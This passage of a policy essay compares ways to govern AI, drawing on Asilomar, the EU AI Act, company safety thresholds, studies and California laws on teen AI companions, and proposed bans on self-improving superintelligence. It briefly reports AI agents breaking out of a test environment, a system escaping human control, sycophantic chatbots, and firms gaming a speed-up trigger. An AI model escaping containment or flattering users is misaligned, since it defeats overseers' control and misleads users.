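Biologists faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Someone might put genes from a cancer virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody could recall the bacteria if they escaped and multiplied. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work.

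They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines forbade some experiments and set two kinds of containment for the rest. Laboratories were divided into four levels, from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility, and scientists doing riskier work had to use weakened bacteria. For some experiments, the bacteria had to be weak enough that fewer than one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

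With weakened bacteria, scientists could probably contain a harm that nobody could otherwise have undone, and they could collect evidence about the risks. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the virus was far less infectious in that form than on its own. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and soon most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

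*Social Control of Technological Risks* cautiously treats this as a success but allows that the scientists may have been lucky. Nobody could calculate the chance of a catastrophe beforehand, and the absence of one does not show that the chance was low. The NIH also had advantages that AI regulators lack. It could withdraw money from laboratories that broke the guidelines, and the researchers belonged to a small community whose members knew each other. Private companies, which the guidelines did not bind, had only just begun to use the technique. AI models are also harder to contain reliably, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents broke out of a test environment.

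The organisers of Asilomar had kept the agenda to laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. This helped the participants agree within four days but left the excluded questions unsettled. In 1984 a judge stopped the first planned release of modified bacteria outdoors, on potato plants, after the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin sued. The release was a new use, and laboratory tests revealed little about its effects. Rifkin also objected to genetic engineering on moral grounds, which no test could address. Scientists did not carry out the field trials until 1987.

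### Learning or delay in Brussels

The EU's AI Act contains several of these devices. Every year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It can also change the training threshold of 10^25 operations without a new law, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, normally within three months.

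Winter and Bullock (2026) explain in *Radical Optionality* why this power matters. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure excludes earlier research and failed attempts, but the bill's threshold would still have needed changing, and that would have required another bill. Winter and Bullock add that the Commission can change the EU's threshold but not the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them.

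The postponement of the high-risk duties is harder to judge. For stand-alone systems such as hiring software, the starting date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame the delay on the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that companies would have to deal with. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for the standards in May 2023, and the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service.

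The European Commission first proposed that the duties start after standards or other help became available, with fixed dates as a backstop. Legislators kept only the dates. The trigger would have spared companies from complying without guidance. But industry experts help write the standards, and they would have gained time by working slowly.

Officials learned from the delay that their own preparations had been too slow, but not whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. Because the postponed duties include keeping logs and technical documentation, officials will probably know less about such treatment in December 2027 than if the duties had started on time. This looks a lot like what McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much but similarly concludes that Brussels only bought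 time.

The same regulation contains a better example of learning. The Act required a review of the banned practices, and legislators added the ban on nudification apps because they had become widely used, though the Grok scandal also pushed legislators to act. They also relaxed companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, after hearing that it burdened small firms. Companies have good reason to tell officials when a rule burdens them. But a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software harmed her, so officials will hear about the harm only if someone is required to look for it.

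### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies already use triggers in their safety policies. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, chooses tests for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can support the same policy, because companies have to do little extra if the sceptics are right.

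The tests don't always give a clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A company that waited for proof might have released the model with weaker safeguards.

In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. This kind of threshold directly addresses Collingridge's dilemma, because the company can act before the effects are obvious. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, made the forecast and decided that the threshold had been met. Outsiders had few ways to check, and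 METR, which saw internal data, said that an August risk report had understated the acceleration. Investors may also have read the statement as good news, since faster progress is much of what they are paying for.

Companies can also loosen their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable for a company in a race, but it lets the least careful developer influence the others' safeguards. Even under California's SB 53, large developers can rewrite their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

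### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid detailed regulation for now while greatly increasing their ability to regulate later. Under their proposal, governments would collect safety information from developers, protect employees who reveal dangers, pay for model testing, require independent audits, and let agencies update legal definitions. They also suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. They think most of this would place very little burden on developers. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

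They call the strategy "radical" because they would spend almost unlimited money on it. If a measure has a 5% chance of helping society through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, they think it is worth funding even though the money will probably be wasted. They also argue that agencies need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to share information, so a government that waits until a danger is obvious will start too late. That argument about timing seems right, and people with opposite forecasts could accept it.

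The strategy improves what officials know more than what they can control. A government might know exactly what each company has built and still find that hospitals and employers cannot manage without it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is hard to change once it exists, and they think the hands-off American approach to the early internet holds up fairly well. But the advertising business that grew under that approach has also been hard to change. Paralegals may lose options too if law firms replace them before the government decides what to do.

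Winter and Bullock also rely on a view about ends. They prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run, and the main harm they want governments to avoid is lost innovation. Someone who thinks clerical work is worth preserving would want to avoid other harms too. She can still support nearly every measure on their list, as they invite their critics to do. But she has no reason to expect that an if-then rule will ever protect that work, because the dangers Winter and Bullock expect to prompt regulation are threats to public safety and national security.

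### Evidence of what?

Officials who plan to revise a rule must first decide what evidence to collect. In the text from Osborne Clarke, the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If hiring software broke discrimination law, its provider would have an incident to report. If the software worked so well that employers stopped hiring recruiters, there would be no incident, and a review based on such reports would not cover the effect on recruiters.

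The Commission's power to add high-risk uses has a similar limit. A new use must belong to one of the eight areas already on the list and be at least as risky as the uses already there. The EPA can change the limit on particles, but Congress decided that the limit should protect health. Adaptive rules like these still depend on ends, which come from an earlier agreement about what counts as harm. Any dispute about the baseline carries over too. Collingridge thought opposed experts might come together by appealing to shared "background values", but Genus and Stirling point out that people often dispute those values too.

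A planned revision can also help people who disagree about ends, because it gives the losers another vote by a known date. In 1965 the British Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder for a trial period. The Act was due to expire in July 1970 unless both Houses voted to make it permanent, and they did so in December 1969. Some supporters of hanging thought that it deterred murderers, and they could watch the murder figures during the trial. Others thought that murderers deserved to die whatever the figures showed, but they too got a second debate and vote.

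The legislator who lost the vote on machine sentencing could ask for a similar clause, ending the courts' permission to use the software after five years unless the legislature renewed it. He would also need the government to keep training judges until then, or the legislature would have little real choice when it voted again.

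## Two hard cases: AI companions for teenagers and AI that improves itself

Legislators can take their time over machine sentencing because courts still have human judges. Two other disputes are more urgent, because many teenagers already talk to AI companions and AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. People disagree about companions partly over harm and partly over what friendship and growing up are for. The dispute over AI that improves itself is about whether to risk damage that nobody could repair.

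### AI companions and loneliness

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone talks to as a friend. Companies such as Character.AI and Replika sell apps for this, but a teenager can use ChatGPT in the same way.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who used AI companions must have had a human friend too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else explains both.

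Experiments can separate these possibilities, because researchers decide who talks to a chatbot. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly gave 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed as a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but did no more to reduce loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were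 more habit-forming.

Ordinary assistants may matter as much as companions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. About 84% said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, and that group met more people in person. Some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Giving up AI did not improve people's mood or general well-being.

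These trials are weak evidence about 13-year-olds. UBC recruited university students, who have plenty of chances to meet people, and Zhao and colleagues recruited people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

### What are friends for at 14?

Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening. She sleeps well, her marks are good, and she calls the chatbot her best friend. Her father is glad that she has company at an age when other children can be cruel. Her mother thinks that a friend is someone who can be hurt or bored, and that a girl learns to be a friend by dealing with that. A trial showing that chatbots don't make teenagers lonelier would reassure the father, but the mother is worried about more than loneliness. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the UBC study, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else, which nobody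 can do for a chatbot.

Parents and children disagree about AI companions less than one might expect. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American parents and their children, aged 11 to 15, two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one the chatbot promised to be there for her, and in the other it offered similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among those who expressed a view, 67% of the children and 53% of the parents preferred the warm chatbot, while 14% of the children and 29% of the parents preferred the plainer one. The children who preferred the warm chatbot reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. The children only read the conversations, so the results show what appeals to them more than how using a chatbot affects them.

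### California's two laws

California has passed two laws on AI companions. One is SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for keeping suicide and self-harm content out of their chatbots' answers, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records votes of 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. An earlier draft also banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, but legislators removed both provisions.

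Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, at the same time. It would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed lobbying by technology companies (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025), and Lima-Strong also thought the governor had largely sided with the companies (*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, 2025). Early in 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but they dropped it after child safety groups objected and said the legislature should handle the matter.

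Legislators then used the ballot measure as the starting point for SB 1119, which the state Senate passed 39 to 0. The June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could change the limits. Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the final law includes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

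### How each approach handles companions

A government that settled the purpose of AI companions first would need an official view of what friends are for at 14. A Catholic school could probably derive one from Pope Leo's question about whether a technology makes life more human. The families Boyd describes could agree to refuse AI friends together, as some do with smartphones. Each group can act soon because its members mostly share an idea of growing up. A state includes both the mother and the father, so it would have to wait for them to agree or overrule one of them.

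Companionship is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although the Act does ban systems that exploit children's age in ways likely to cause them significant harm. If legislators added companionship to the list, a company could try to avoid the rules by calling its chatbot a homework helper. California's legislators avoided this problem by basing their definition on what a chatbot can do. SB 243 covers any chatbot that gives human-like answers and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and exempts those that people use only for tasks such as customer service. ChatGPT is unlikely to qualify for that exemption. But California's definition still focuses on social use, while the people who became less lonely in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had mostly used AI for work.

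Rules against harm work well for suicide, because the mother, the father and OpenAI all want to prevent it. They are hard to apply to loneliness, since the harm depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In UBC's experiment, students who chatted with Sam were no lonelier than those who kept a journal, and in a better mood, but they were lonelier than those who texted a stranger. To judge whether the chatbot harms the girl, a legislator has to decide what she would otherwise do with her evenings. If she would scroll through videos, as six in ten of Gallup's respondents often or always do when lonely, the chatbot may do her no harm.

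People can agree on a time limit without agreeing on any of this. A doctor might support one so that children sleep, a teacher so that they do their homework, and a company because it prefers a limit to a ban. It is harder to agree on how a chatbot should talk. The June version of SB 1119 prohibited "excessively sycophantic" answers, meaning flattery that keeps users engaged to the point of impairing their judgement. In Kim and colleagues' warm conversation, the chatbot told the pupil, "I've got your back no matter what happens." Both parents could have voted for the bill, but the father would call that message kind and the mother might call it sycophantic.

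A vote can settle the wording for now, but teenagers, the people most affected, can't vote. A citizens' assembly could include 15-year-olds, and legislators could at least ask them for their views. Campaigners also seem to care who writes a rule. In the argument over the ballot measure, some who wanted stricter laws opposed a process run by a company and one advocacy group.

California has mostly taken small steps, moving from a reminder every three hours to a time limit within eleven months. Neither step settled whether companies should design friends for children. Legislators also gave officials a way to learn, by requiring operators to report from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more teenagers are in distress or that chatbots have got better at detecting it, and the number would not measure loneliness. Officials could learn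 more by paying for trials like UBC's with younger people, but a 14-year-old will be an adult before a long trial ends.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

"Self-improving AI" means AI that does the research needed to build a more capable successor. Many researchers expect it to be the quickest way to reach superintelligence, which usually means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. Companies have already started using AI in this research, and METR thinks its help probably explains most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress.

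To see why people worry, suppose a company needs 12 months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. The following ones would take six months, three months and six weeks. However many the company built, it would finish them all within 24 months. But if AI halved the time once and gave no further speed-up, the company would produce a model every six months. METR's estimate is consistent with both scenarios. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress, and a model that excels at tasks with checkable answers may still be poor at choosing what to research. Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders with little evidence.

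The worst fear is that a very capable system permanently escapes human control. If each new model carried a 1% chance of that, the chance over 20 models would be about 18%. Nobody knows the real figure, and nineteen safe models would be poor evidence about the twentieth if it could do things the others could not.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and two bills

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can develop it safely and controllably. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that nobody should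 build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

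### Does a ban need an agreed purpose?

The phrase "public buy-in" can support the view that people must agree on the purpose of superintelligence before anyone builds it. Voters asked to approve it would want to know what it would do, who would control it, and what would happen to their work. If it could outperform everyone at everything, whoever chose its goals might be choosing for the whole world, and nobody could correct the choice later. On this view, governments cannot postpone the question of its purpose the way they did with electricity.

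Other supporters of a ban think people need to agree only on a danger. Bannon and Rice probably agree on very little about how Americans should live, but both can want people to keep control of machines. Congress regulated steamboat boilers without deciding where anyone should travel, and it could ban superintelligence without deciding what AI is for.

These two views are more compatible than they seem, because one is mostly about lifting a ban and the other about imposing it. A country could adopt a ban because of the danger and debate the purpose while the ban lasts. Even lifting it might not require a shared purpose, since a patient who hopes for a cure and a general who hopes for better defences could both vote to lift it. That would be reasonable if many people ended up controlling many systems, as with electricity. But if one company or government controlled the only superintelligence,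 the patient would have unknowingly voted for the general's purpose.

### The case against a ban

Some opponents of a ban accept the danger but object that nobody can define what to ban. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the Sanders and Casar bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar's narrower ban has a similar problem, because companies already use AI every day to help build AI. If the ban covered only research with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee click "approve".

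Banning superintelligence also has a downside, because cures could arrive later. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 units worse than a good outcome, and getting cures ten years later would do 10 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Americans told Anthropic that curing diseases was among their main hopes for AI, so many of them might think the delay would do more than 10 units of harm.

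The most serious objection is that a ban in one country might not lower the chance of catastrophe. If American companies stopped and less careful developers abroad carried on, the danger could even grow. Supporters answer that governments should negotiate a ban that others will join, and that training the largest models takes data centres too big to hide. The second point gets weaker as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

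Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentrating power applies to a ban too. An agency that could inspect every large data centre would be powerful, and perhaps hard to abolish once the danger had passed. Scientists may also be unable to show that superintelligence is safe without building systems close to it, so a ban that lasts until they agree it is safe could last forever. Supporters can reply that researchers have plenty to learn from existing models, which is true today but does not show that they could ever learn enough.

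### How the other approaches handle self-improvement

Rules based on a stated purpose barely apply when a company builds a more capable model for its own researchers. The model has no customers to make promises to, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

People with very different forecasts support audits and incident reports, but incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Agreement on Casar's ban would be more valuable. A trade unionist, a worried scientist and a religious conservative could each find a reason to support it, but they would disagree once they had to decide how much help from AI is too much.

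A procedure could produce a decision in one country, but the Statement asks only for "strong public buy-in", without defining how much support is enough or whose support counts. In the Ipsos survey, Nigerians were far more hopeful about AI at work than Americans were, and a vote in the United States would not bind Nigerians or Chinese developers.

Taking small steps depends on being able to repair a mistake before the next step. A government could still take some, such as increasing the number of auditors, but it would be treating an error that nobody could survive as one it could fix later. Planned revision works slightly better if legislators write a trigger in advance. For example, they might require a company to stop when outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the speed of its research. The evaluators would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and companies would have a good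 reason to keep the measured speed-up just below threefold.

### The two cases side by side

In each cell of the table, the verdict for AI companions comes before the slash and the verdict for self-improving AI comes after it. For self-improving AI, "purpose first" means a ban until the public agrees on what superintelligence is for, and "rules against harm" means a ban based on the danger alone.

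| | Decides while people disagree | Prevents serious harm | Losers accept it | People can undo mistakes | First mover does not set direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose first | no / no | no / partly | no / no | partly / yes | yes / partly |
| Stated purpose | yes / no | partly / no | yes / no | partly / no | no / no |
| Rules against harm | yes / partly | partly / partly | yes / no | partly / yes | no / partly |
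| Shared rule, different reasons | yes / yes | partly / no | partly / partly | partly / no | partly / no |
| Fair procedure | yes / partly | depends / depends | partly / partly | partly / depends | depends / depends |
| Small steps | yes / yes | partly / no | yes / no | partly / no | no / no |
| Planned revision | yes / yes | partly / partly | yes / partly | partly / partly | no / no |

Every approach except agreeing on a purpose first can produce a rule on companions now. For AI that improves itself, a company has no purpose to state, and people may never agree on a shared one. Congress could agree on the danger without agreeing on anything else, but it has not. Votes work only within a country. Reporting rules, small steps and triggers can pass immediately, mostly because they require less of companies than a ban would.

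Teenagers would have no protection while legislators waited for an agreed view of friendship. The other approaches can reduce the risk of suicide but do little about loneliness, and rules based on a stated purpose don't cover companions sold as something else. A ban on superintelligence would prevent harm only where it applied. A trigger might stop a dangerous project if officials set it low enough, while stated purposes, reports and small steps would let the project continue. Even a fair vote could leave people unprotected, because they might vote against protection.

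The father would resent the state telling him that the AI companion his daughter considers her best friend is not a friend. Companies can accept a stated purpose or a suicide protocol, and both parents can accept a small step or a rule due for review. Time limits are harder on teenagers, who would lose some of their evenings with their companions and could not vote on the limits. A ban on self-improving AI would take away a company's business and perhaps a patient's cure, but someone who expects a catastrophe would not be satisfied with small steps or a company's description of its own product. Reports, votes and triggers give each side something, though probably too little for those who are most afraid.

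Every approach to companions gets the same result on reversibility, because legislators can amend the law every year but cannot undo what happened to the girl at 14. A government can lift a ban on superintelligence, but nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control. Approaches that let the work continue therefore fail this test, although a trigger might stop the work in time. If the question goes to a vote, only a decision to wait is reversible.

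An official view of friendship would limit what companies could turn companions into. Time limits and rules against flattery do some of this, because they reduce what a company gains by keeping a child talking. Suicide protocols, stated purposes, small steps and reviews still let the company decide how a companion behaves. A ban on superintelligence stops companies in the country that adopts it from deciding the technology's direction, but it doesn't stop companies elsewhere. Reports, small steps and triggers let developers keep choosing what to build, and developers also hold most of the evidence about how fast they are building it. Voters could decide to take either choice away from companies or to leave it with them.
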